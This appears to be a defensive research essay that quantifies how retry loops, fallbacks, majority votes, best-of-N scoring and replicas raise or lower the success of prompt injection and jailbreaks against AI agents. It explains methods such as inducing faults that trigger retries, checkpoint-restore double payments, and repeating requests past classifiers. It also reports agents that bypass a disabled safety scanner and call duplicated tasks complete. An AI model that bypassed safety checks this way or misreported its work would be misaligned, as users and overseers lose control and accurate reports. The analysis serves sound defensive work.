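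"Attempt" also means different things in different tests. CAISI repeated the same attacks, while UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the 15 attempts in Gray Swan's tracker as 15 different attacks. The tracker's figures therefore apply better to an attacker who sends several different messages than to a planted page that one agent keeps rereading.

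OpenAI reports the success rate of indirect prompt injection against GPT-5.6 as an average over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the rates as 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Such an average is a poor guide to how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Fifteen attempts would succeed at least once in 44% of scenarios if every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, but in only 3.77% of scenarios if the attack always worked in those and never in the others.

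### When a test finds no successes

Anthropic says the largest gains in agent safety from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. This is a good result, but it doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

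A larger problem is that a test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each for Anthropic and recorded no successful attacks. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then devised an attack that worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. Running the firm's scenarios more times would not have revealed his attack, because repeats show only whether the prepared attacks sometimes succeed.

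Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes small models that researchers had trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts on AgentDojo. Automated attackers that rewrote their text for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had chosen because simple attacks worked on them before the training. The comparison doesn't show how much the rewriting helped, because the first figure counts single attempts and the second counts tasks broken after about 250 tries. Even without any learning, 250 independent attempts, each with a 0.4% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

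A set of 250 rewritten texts may also contain fewer than 250 different attacks. In the same research, two automated tools attacked one small model, and the researchers trained one copy of it on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 and the other 4,282, yet new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in as many as 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in new words. An agent that resists the trick will probably resist most of the reworded versions too.

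## Which failures a system retries

Every time the victim's system reruns a step that reads planted text, the attacker gets another attempt without doing anything more. Whether the system reruns a step depends on the *retry loop*, the code that checks the step's result and either accepts it or starts another run.

Suppose the attack fails on the first attempt. If the loop accepts the harmless result, the attacker gets no second chance. The attacker gains only if the loop rejects that result. It may do so because the operator has classed a safe outcome, such as a refusal, as a failure, or because the attacker has caused a fault, such as a malformed answer. Now suppose the attack succeeds on the first attempt, but a later fault makes the loop discard the result. The discarded attempt still counts, because a retry can't recall an email the agent has already sent. Retries therefore help an attacker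 when at least one of these conditions holds:

- the system classes a safe outcome as a failure
- the attacker can cause failures that the system retries
- an abandoned attempt can already have done harm

If none of them holds, retries add little risk.

No public experiment appears to have planted a fixed text, varied only the number of automatic retries and counted the harmful actions that followed. The percentages in the worked examples are therefore illustrations, and most of the evidence is indirect, coming from software documentation and experiments on related questions.

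### Refusals classed as errors

Suppose an agent obeys an instruction planted by an attacker on 5% of attempts and refuses on the other 95%. The attacker has a 5% chance of success if the system accepts refusals, but about a 40% chance if it treats them as errors and allows up to ten attempts.

Software that retries only on error codes won't retry refusals if the provider doesn't report them as errors. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier (a separate model that screens requests and answers) declines a request, the developer's program receives a normal response with a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. But the model can also refuse in prose, without the classifier. If a retry loop expects a filled-in form, that refusal fails the format check like any other malformed answer, and the loop may retry it even though the operator never decided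 to retry refusals.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes agent frameworks that accept a wrong final answer as the end of the task but treat a refusal or an invalid output as a recoverable error and try again, with a prompt such as "Previous attempt failed". Models with extra training against attacks refused or produced invalid output at the first step in 47% to 77% of cases. In one example, a Llama 3 model refused to handle files at the first, third and fifth steps, and the task timed out at the tenth. The paper treats such refusals as a loss of competence, which is why an operator might want to retry them, but the retry loop can't distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones.

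Some software retries refusals on purpose, and Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing models, has a setting for this. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that a simple retry may succeed when a request is near a filter's decision boundary. Attackers also gain most from repeating these requests, because the filter blocks them only some of the time. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect's basic agent doesn't retry refusals by default, while another of its agents retries them up to three times. If each attempt had a 5% chance of compliance, the first attempt and three retries would give the attacker about a 19% chance overall. Retrying is reasonable when testing a model's abilities, because a refusal would otherwise look like a failure to solve the task, but the same setting would weaken a safeguard in a deployed agent.

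Other software sends a refused request to a different model, called a fallback. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. By default, any error on the service can trigger a fallback, including downtime or a moderation flag. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes similar software that lets operators set separate fallbacks for content-policy errors and other errors. In one example, a request blocked at one provider goes to another provider's model.

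If every refusal sends the request to the next model, a chain of models is at least as vulnerable as its weakest member. If the first model complies 1% of the time and the second 20%, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or about 21%. Anthropic restricts which models can serve as fallbacks, sets safeguards according to each model's capability, and does not retry refusals in categories with no recommended fallback. It also notes that harmless cybersecurity or biology work can trigger its classifiers, so a fallback often serves a legitimate user. Falling back to a less capable model makes sense when the danger comes from expert knowledge. It offers less protection against prompt injection, since a weak model can forward a private file as easily as a strong one.

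The 40% figure for ten attempts assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is the same for every planted text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually results in another refusal. Depending on how much p varies between texts, the true figure for a loop that retries refusals could be anywhere between 5% and 40%.

A safety checker can create the same problem if the agent responds to each rejection with a new proposal. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), the system automatically accepts the agent's last proposal after three rejections. If that proposal is unsafe, it goes ahead even though the checker's three interceptions are counted as successes. The paper also re-analyses its runs under a stricter rule, in which three consecutive rejections end the task as a failure.

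### Failures that an attacker can cause

A more careful loop accepts refusals and retries only faults, such as malformed output. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. The attack succeeds with probability p, the attempt fails harmlessly and triggers a retry with probability r, or the agent finishes the task normally. Let h be the chance that the attack ever succeeds. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability p, and with probability r the loop is back where it started, with the same chance h as before. Therefore

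h = p + r × h, which gives h = p/(1 − r).

If the loop allows at most N attempts, the chance is p(1 − r^N)/(1 − r). Both formulas assume that p and r stay the same from one attempt to the next. The table uses a p of 5%.

| Chance that an attempt triggers a retry (r) | 1 attempt | Up to 3 attempts | Up to 10 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 5% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 25% |
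| 95% | 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 100% |

In the first row, random faults interrupt 10% of attempts, and retries raise the attacker's chance from 5% to only 5.6%. Without retries, some of those faults would have stopped the attack by accident. Retries remove that protection but give the attacker no other advantage. In the second row, the attacker has found a way to make 80% of attempts fail harmlessly. Most attempts that would have finished normally now end in a fault, and each fault gives the attacker another chance. In the last row, the loop retries every refusal.

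Causing faults helps the attacker only if it doesn't weaken the attack too much. Raising r from 10% to 80% cuts 1 − r from 0.9 to 0.2, a factor of 4.5. If the text that causes the faults also cuts p by more than that factor, to below about 1.1%, the attacker is worse off. An attacker who controls a separate tool or web service may not face this trade-off, because the service can cause the faults while the planted text stays the same.

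Researchers have begun to treat such induced failures as a threat. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) considers attackers who can't change the agent's code but can influence error conditions through ordinary documents, web addresses and requests. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) considers attackers who supply repeated errors, timeouts or invalid feedback to keep an agent working without progress. *CARI* (2026) tested coding agents with no step limit. Once hostile content had influenced the agents, all five models tested kept retrying for as many rounds as the attacker specified. The last two papers show that an operator can't assume r is a fixed property of the system, but they are about wasted computation and don't show that the extra rounds led to other harmful actions.

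Agents also often retry without an attacker's encouragement. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) examined what agents did immediately after their first failed tool call. Depending on the model, they called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases and ended the task in fewer than 12%.

A system may be able to make more attempts than any one of its settings suggests, because retries at different layers multiply. Pydantic's *Retries*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework Pydantic AI, distinguishes eight layers of retries. Most model providers' software tries a request up to three times by default, while Temporal, a workflow engine that can run the agent's model requests, keeps retrying unless the operator sets a limit. In one of Pydantic's examples, an agent that allows three model requests for its final answer can send 18 requests over the network, because the provider's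 software can try each request three times and the layer below can try each of those twice.

At most three of those 18 requests give the attacker a chance to hijack the agent, because a request that fails on a dropped connection or an overloaded server returns no output for the agent to act on. The network retries add only cost and delay. Retry settings matter more when the system rejects an answer or a tool call that the model has already produced. Pydantic AI allows one retry for each of these by default, but it counts retries separately for each tool and resets the count whenever the tool succeeds. A tool that alternates between success and failure can therefore fail many times in a run without exceeding its limit.

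A failure can also lead an agent to try a different method, which the formula doesn't cover. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studies attacks that disable a protective tool. If an agent should scan a file before uploading it and the scanner becomes unavailable, the agent may look for a way to upload the file without the scan. The attacker doesn't have to plant an instruction to skip the scan, since the agent is trying to finish the user's task. A fault in a safety check therefore calls for different treatment from a fault in an ordinary tool, because each failure may make the next attempt more dangerous if the agent can continue without the check.

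### Harm from abandoned attempts

The formula p/(1 − r) assumes that every failed attempt is harmless, but an agent can do harm before it produces an answer. Suppose it reads planted text, forwards a private file and then returns a malformed summary. The loop discards the summary and runs the step again. This time the agent ignores the planted text and returns a correct summary, which is all the user sees.

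Checking only the final answer can therefore greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose the attack hijacks 5% of attempts (p), and 80% of attempts (r), hijacked or not, end in a fault that triggers a retry. The loop then makes five attempts on average. The chance that the final answer comes from a hijacked attempt is still 5%, but the chance that at least one attempt is hijacked is p/(1 − r(1 − p)), or about 21%. A system that held back every action until it had accepted the answer would keep the risk at 5%.

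Engineers already have a partial remedy for repeated actions, which is to make operations *idempotent*, so that repeating them has no further effect. Marking a support ticket as closed is idempotent, but sending an email is not, because repeating it delivers a second email. A service can make such operations idempotent with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the caller attaches to a request and reuses on every retry. If the service has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again.

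*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate actions after accidental failures, using 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When a service had carried out a request but its confirmation got lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before trying again. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the request was still on its way, the strongest models repeated the action in 56% of runs, because a delayed request looks the same to the check as one that never arrived. Li proves that checking can't prevent this unless the agent knows the longest time a request might take.

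Offering a key on every operation that changes something reduced duplicates from 28% of runs to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had either omitted the key on its first attempt or changed it on the retry. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they duplicated an action, so their reports would have given users little warning.

Attackers can cause such duplicates deliberately. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a direct test of an attack on automatic retries. Some agent frameworks save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, and restore it after a crash. In the attack, the person the agent pays also controls another service that the agent uses. After the payment, that service crashes the agent, the framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again. The bank would reject a second request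 with the same reference number, but the model generates a new one, so the second payment looks like a separate transaction.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a Qwen3 model and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without. If the true rate were 74%, ten out of ten would happen about 5% of the time, so the test shows that the weakness exists but doesn't measure its rate precisely. It also covers only one model and one set-up. The attacker doesn't need to persuade the model to do anything harmful, because the user requested the payment and the attacker profits when the system repeats it.

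Keys work only if the retry reuses them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the time period. If the model rewords an email on the second attempt, the key changes and the service will treat it as a new email. Software can avoid this by saving the original request and resending it unchanged. Zheng and colleagues propose a different defence, in which another model compares each new action with a log of earlier ones and returns the recorded result if it finds one that means the same thing. They had not built it when they published their paper, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or fall victim to attacks.

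Idempotence also doesn't prevent the first harmful action. An idempotency key guarantees that a service carries out a request at most once. This keeps an intended payment from going through twice, but it doesn't help if planted text causes the agent to send a private file to a stranger. It also doesn't help if one attempt emails the file and a later attempt uploads it to a website, because the two actions have different keys and both go ahead.

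Tests of retrying systems need to treat reversible and irreversible mistakes differently. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), an agent that makes a reversible mistake still passes if it eventually chooses a suitable tool and does nothing unsafe beforehand. For irreversible actions such as a credential leak, an agent that fails on the first call fails the test, even if later attempts succeed.

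### Retries that keep the earlier context

A fresh retry starts again from the original input with no record of the failed attempt, so it is an independent draw with the same probability of success, p. Many agents instead continue the same conversation, adding the failed output and an error message to what the model reads. The second attempt's chance of success then depends on what happened in the first.

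Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and the system retries once after any refusal. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's overall chance is 9.8%. If the added context raises the chance on the second attempt to 20%, the overall chance is 24%. If the model has become more cautious and the chance on the second attempt is only 0.5%, the overall chance is 5.5%.

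Retrying after a refusal could make another refusal either more or less likely. Anthropic warns developers that if they continue a conversation after a classifier refusal without removing or rewording the offending message, further refusals will follow. In that case, keeping the context protects the system, and clearing it restores the attacker's chances, especially if the planted text is still in the document that the agent will read again. But a message such as "Previous attempt failed" after a refusal suggests to the model that refusing was a mistake. When the model stops calling tools, Inspect's basic agent sends a default message that begins "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". That is sensible if the model has forgotten a step, but a model that has just declined in prose would receive the same encouragement.

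Developers add such messages because they make agents more reliable. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that often apologised after a tool error instead of trying to recover. The developers added specific guidance to each error, such as a note that a file had changed, and capped these prompts at three for the same error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) studies how the way an error is delivered affects what an agent does next, for example whether the error stays in the tool's output or appears again as a message in the user's turn. It also says that some errors should end the attempt. If a system denies permission, the agent can't fix the problem and should stop and tell the user.

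Error messages can also carry an attacker's text into the next attempt. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents carried out instructions that attackers had placed in tool output. A tool's error message is part of that output, so an attacker who controls the tool can choose when the agent retries and what it reads first. Pydantic warns that feedback on a rejected answer may quote the model's words, which may themselves quote untrusted input. Its framework therefore labels the feedback as coming from the application and puts tags around the quoted text. The feedback stays in the conversation history, so the model will see it again if the operator reuses that history for a later task.

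A small experiment suggests that changing what the model sees before a retry can help more than just sampling again. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* tested retries on tasks where unsuitable tools could distract the model from suitable ones. The paper's upper bound on how often the model chose a suitable tool was 50% without a retry and 57% with one fresh retry. If every task had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, one retry would have raised the rate to 75%. When the researchers removed the tool that the model had wrongly chosen the first time, one retry raised the upper bound to 63%.

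## Choosing among several answers by vote, score or unanimity

A retry loop keeps the first result it accepts. Other systems sample several outputs for the same input, then take a vote, pick the highest-scoring one or require them all to agree. Extra samples can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on the rule.

The rule for choosing among answers can matter a great deal even without an attacker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a data set with thousands of answers by a Llama 3 8B model to each of 128 mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct on 98% of the problems, but the majority vote was correct on only about 43%. Someone who can recognise a correct answer would solve more than twice as many problems as someone who relies on the vote. An attacker who sees every output and needs only one harmful answer has the same advantage.

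### Any, most or all of five draws

Suppose an attack compromises each of five draws independently with probability p. If one compromised draw is enough, the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. If the system follows the majority, the attacker has to compromise at least three draws, which happens with probability 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵. If the system acts only when all five draws agree, the attacker has to compromise all five, which happens with probability p⁵.

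| Chance of compromising one draw (p) | Any of five | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.12% | below 0.001% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.8% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 7.8% |
| 90% | above 99.9% | 99% | 59% |

A majority vote helps the defender when p is below 50% and the attacker when it is above. Adding voters strengthens both effects. When p is 60%, the attacker's chance of success rises from 68% with five voters to about 83% with 21 and 98% with 101.

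Voting reduces random errors because they usually affect well under half of runs. But an attacker can search for text that succeeds in a larger share of runs. If the 11% and 81% success rates that CAISI and UK AISI measured for old and new attacks applied to every scenario, a majority vote of five would cut the old attack's rate to about 1% and raise the new one's to 95%.

Voting also relies on uncompromised answers agreeing. This is reasonable for a choice between "allow" and "block", but five uncompromised summaries of a document will probably all be worded differently. An attacker who dictates the output can make the compromised answers identical. If the system picks the most common answer and the uncompromised ones all differ, the attacker needs only two compromised answers out of five to win. When p is 20%, the chance of this is 26%, compared with 5.8% if three were needed.

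Unanimity is the safest of these rules, but it blocks more legitimate work. If each draw is correct 90% of the time, a majority of five is correct 99% of the time, while all five are correct only 59%. Unanimity also lets an attacker stop a task by compromising a single draw.

The protection can disappear if the system retries when the answers disagree. Suppose it keeps drawing sets of five until all five agree, and honest answers always match. The attacker's chance of success is then p⁵/(p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵). If p is 60%, this is 88%, compared with 7.8% if the system stops after one set.

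### Selecting the answer with the best score

With best-of-N selection, the attacker's chance of success depends on how the scorer ranks compromised answers. If it always ranks them last, the system returns one only when all N draws are compromised, which has probability p^N. If it always ranks them first, one compromised draw is enough, and the probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If its ranking is unrelated to whether an answer is compromised, the probability stays at p. With five draws and a 5% chance that each is compromised, the probability can therefore range from almost zero to 23%. These figures cover only the returned answer, and a rejected draw may already have sent an email.

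Research on ordinary mistakes had already found that a flawed checker limits the value of resampling. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that generate programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and more sampling doesn't improve the tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts, because the models solved easy tasks quickly and later attempts went to harder ones. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in one comparison, even without counting the computation used.

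The same limit applies to harmful outputs. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of harmless outputs and 10% of harmful ones, and the system draws again after every rejection. Under Iyengar's formula, the chance that the accepted output is harmful is eventually

0.10p / (0.10p + 0.95(1 − p)).

At a p of 5%, drawing until acceptance gives a 0.55% chance of accepting a harmful output, barely more than the 0.5% chance on a single draw. But if the attacker raises p to 95%, the chance is 9.5% on a single draw and 67% when drawing until acceptance, because there are so few harmless outputs to accept that the system usually keeps drawing until the checker mistakenly accepts a harmful one.

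A checker's error rate can also change when the operator installs a better model. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar measured the chance that a wrong program passes, which rose on one set of programming tasks from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but simple tests are less likely to catch them.

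Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, tested answer selection on harmful requests. They took 714 prompts from three public collections and drew 256 answers to each from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Llama Guard removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model, trained to score answer quality, selected the highest-scoring answer from the rest. They then used HarmBench's classifier to check whether the selected answer was unsafe.

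When the system drew only one answer, 9.1% of those that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 answers, the rate rose to 13.4% when a reward model called Beaver selected the answer, but fell to 6.8% when another, called Skywork, selected from the same answers with the same filter. In 1.6% of cases, the filter left no safe answer to choose from. In nearly all the other failures, an unsafe answer outscored every safe one, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork.

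These changes are small compared with those in the best-of-N jailbreaking experiments, because the attacker gets only the answer that the scorer picks. But Wachi and colleagues show that the risk can grow much larger. It depends on whether safe or unsafe answers produce the highest scores, rather than on which have the better average. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every possible safe answer, the system will return one about 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% with 500. In a simulation where 1% of candidates were unsafe answers with highly variable scores, the system picked one in 2.3% of cases with one draw and 99.96% with 8,192.

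A possible defence is to limit how strongly the system favours high scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that this caps the risk, however many answers the system draws. But it doesn't always do better than taking the top-scoring answer. With Skywork and 256 answers, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top score. The Skywork results come from a limited number of draws, so they don't guarantee that the rate would stay low with many more.

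Their safety labels come from an automated classifier, and the prompts were not designed to exploit the scorer. An attacker who changes the prompt can also change the set of candidate answers. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2025) found that best-of-N selection returned unsafe answers more often when an attack made the candidates more alike.

### When draws fail together

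The calculations for five draws treat p as a single known number. A test with one run per input measures only the average p, which is a poor guide to how well a vote will work. The table shows four sets of inputs with the same average p of 5%.

| How p varies between inputs | Any of five | Majority of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every input | 23% | 0.12% | below 0.001% |
| 50% on one input in 10, zero on the rest | 9.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
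| 80% on one input in 16, zero on the rest | 6.2% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 100% on one input in 20, zero on the rest | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The random draws are independent in every row, but in the lower rows they tend to fail on the same inputs. In the last row, voting doesn't help because all five copies of the model make the same mistake. Planted text could easily cause this, since every copy reads the same words and has the same weaknesses.

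Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

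Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 or so that independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds its results.

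Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that they are useless. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method is attracting interest again because language models make extra versions cheap to write.

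The million test inputs were random, so shared failures affected only about 0.1% of them. A vote would still have prevented many errors in normal use. But an attacker would look for inputs on which several programs fail, and could use them even if they were as rare as one in 500,000.

Different language models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second data set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

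These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often two models are wrong together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader measure. It draws repeated answers from two models, takes every pairing in which at least one answer is wrong, and calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. Even large groups of models can be unanimously wrong, though this is rare. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

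Adding judges can run into the same problem. Iyengar studied eight language models judging answers to mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models, so a majority vote would accept them too. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The extra judgements barely changed final accuracy. On a set of difficult science questions, however, fewer judges accepted the wrong answers, and nine judgements improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

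With enough candidate answers, adding more judgements makes the accepted answers less reliable if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. A defender can measure both factors, but only for the kind of attack tested. If an attacker finds text that fools most judges, voting that used to make accepted answers more reliable will make them less reliable.

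The studies of shared mistakes used ordinary questions, so they don't directly measure how often one attack compromises several models. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, which are better evidence, attacks that had worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too, but those that had worked on Qwen3 VL never worked on the most resistant one. Using different models can therefore help if some of them resist the attack, but the number of models is a poor guide to how much protection they provide.

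### Replicas and Byzantine faults

Engineers often run several copies of a component, called *replicas*, so that a system keeps working when some of them fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises the classical results that a system needs 2f + 1 replicas in total to survive f that crash, and 3f + 1 to survive f that are Byzantine, meaning they may do anything.

The larger number is needed because the system cannot determine whether a silent replica is faulty or only slow. Out of n replicas, f may never reply, so the system has to be able to decide after n − f replies. But if the silent replicas are only slow, f of the replies received could be false, leaving n − 2f true ones. For the true replies to outnumber the false ones, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

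The guarantee holds only while no more than f replicas are faulty. Four replicas can tolerate one fault. If an attack has an independent 5% chance of compromising each replica, the chance that it compromises more than one is only 1.4%. If the chance per replica is 60%, the chance of exceeding the limit is 82% with four replicas and 90% with seven, which can tolerate two faults. In large groups, the limit is likely to be exceeded once the chance per replica passes one-third, not one-half. Beyond the limit, the proof no longer rules out a successful attack, though the attack may still fail. If the same text compromises every copy of a model, adding copies won't keep the system within the limit.

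*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) says Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures, an assumption it calls unsafe for language models. But the mathematical result applies to any f faulty replicas, whatever caused the faults. Designers need independence, or some other evidence, to argue that more than f replicas are unlikely to fail at once. The paper recommends assuming that models may fail together if they share a family, prompt template or reference documents, unless measurements show otherwise. Even models from different families can share training data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that more agents can become compromised over time if an attack spreads between them.

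*The Six Sigma Agent* avoids the larger requirement by treating model errors as crashes that are "incorrect but not adversarial", and uses majority voting with 2f + 1 agents. A wrong answer isn't a crash, because the agent still replies, but 2f + 1 agents can be enough if a trusted program counts the votes. The agents then don't have to reach agreement among themselves, and f + 1 matching correct answers outvote f wrong ones. This works only if no more than f agents are wrong, which is a reasonable hope for random errors but not for text chosen to compromise them all.

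Language models may also fail to carry out an agreement procedure properly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of Qwen3 agents exchanged messages to settle on a number, and a single disruptive agent made their success rate collapse. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents could fail to agree even when few enough were faulty for the classical guarantee of agreement to apply. Adding conventional filtering algorithms restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. Running the procedure in ordinary software is therefore safer, but it can't correct a majority that has obeyed the same planted text.

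### Changing the input before voting

Some defences change the input each time to try to make the answers less alike. *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of a user's prompt and randomly alters some characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each reply is a successful jailbreak. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote of these verdicts and returns one of the replies whose verdict matches the majority.

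The majority column for five draws applies to a version of SmoothLLM with five altered copies and a perfect judge, where p is the chance that an altered copy produces a harmful reply. The defence works if the alterations push p well below one half. If p stays above one half, the majority of verdicts will probably be "jailbreak", in which case SmoothLLM returns a harmful reply under its published definition.

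The method therefore assumes that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests, which is true of some attacks. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) explains that SmoothLLM was based on the observation that small character changes greatly weaken adversarial suffixes, the strings that attacks such as GCG add to a request. But an instruction in plain language usually remains clear despite a few typing errors. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that character changes work well against GCG but give only moderate protection against PAIR, which uses ordinary language. The changes also make the model worse at normal tasks. The paper proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, which should harm ordinary requests less but may also preserve the meaning of an attack.

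SmoothLLM also depends on its judge's accuracy. If altered copies produce harmful replies 5% of the time, a five-copy vote with a perfect judge returns a harmful reply 0.12% of the time. If the judge marks 10% of harmful replies as safe, the vote can return one of those, and the rate rises to about 0.6%.

According to the 2025 survey, SmoothLLM partly resisted two attacks that its creators had adapted to target it. Testing adapted attacks is better than testing only existing ones, but outside attackers may think of different ones.

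SmoothLLM and best-of-N jailbreaking both make many copies of a request with similar random character changes. The attacker needs only one copy to succeed, while the defence allows a harmful reply only if most of its copies succeed. This should protect against requests that worked once by luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text requests again at temperature 1, they worked less than half the time on average on every model. A majority vote would therefore probably have rejected many of them, but not any that worked nearly every time.

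The attacker can also repeat the whole procedure, because SmoothLLM makes new random changes for each request. A five-copy vote that fails 0.12% of the time has about a 69% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent requests.

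## Limits on attempts and safety checks that do not vary

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A defender can reduce that 63% by lowering the chance of success per attempt, capping the number of attempts, making the attempts less independent, or detecting the attacker before an attempt works. The table shows the effect of each defence on this attacker, using illustrative numbers. The last column gives the change that would bring the chance back to about 60%.

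| Defence | Chance of at least one success | What restores about 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | – |
| p falls from 1% to 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 attempts |
| Each account gets 10 attempts | 9.6% | 10 accounts |
| A separate check gives the same text the same verdict every time | 5% | A new text for each attempt |
| Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting the account banned | 9.1% | 10 accounts |

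### Lowering the chance per attempt

An attacker needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of success when each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 693 when the chance is 0.1% and 6,931 when it is 0.01%. A person typing one request a minute would need about an hour, nearly 12 hours and more than 115 hours, respectively. But a program that sends ten requests a second can make 6,931 attempts in under 12 minutes.

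Two defences that each cut the average p tenfold can also leave an attacker with very different chances of success. Suppose p starts at 1% on every harmful request. One defence lowers it to 0.1% on all of them, while another blocks 90% of requests completely and doesn't affect the rest. The average is 0.1% in both cases. Over 100 attempts at one request, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of success against the first defence. Against the second, the chance is zero for 90% of requests and 63% for the rest. Attackers who would accept any of several harmful answers can switch to a request that still works, and those who plant text for AI agents to read can practise first and use the wording with the highest p.

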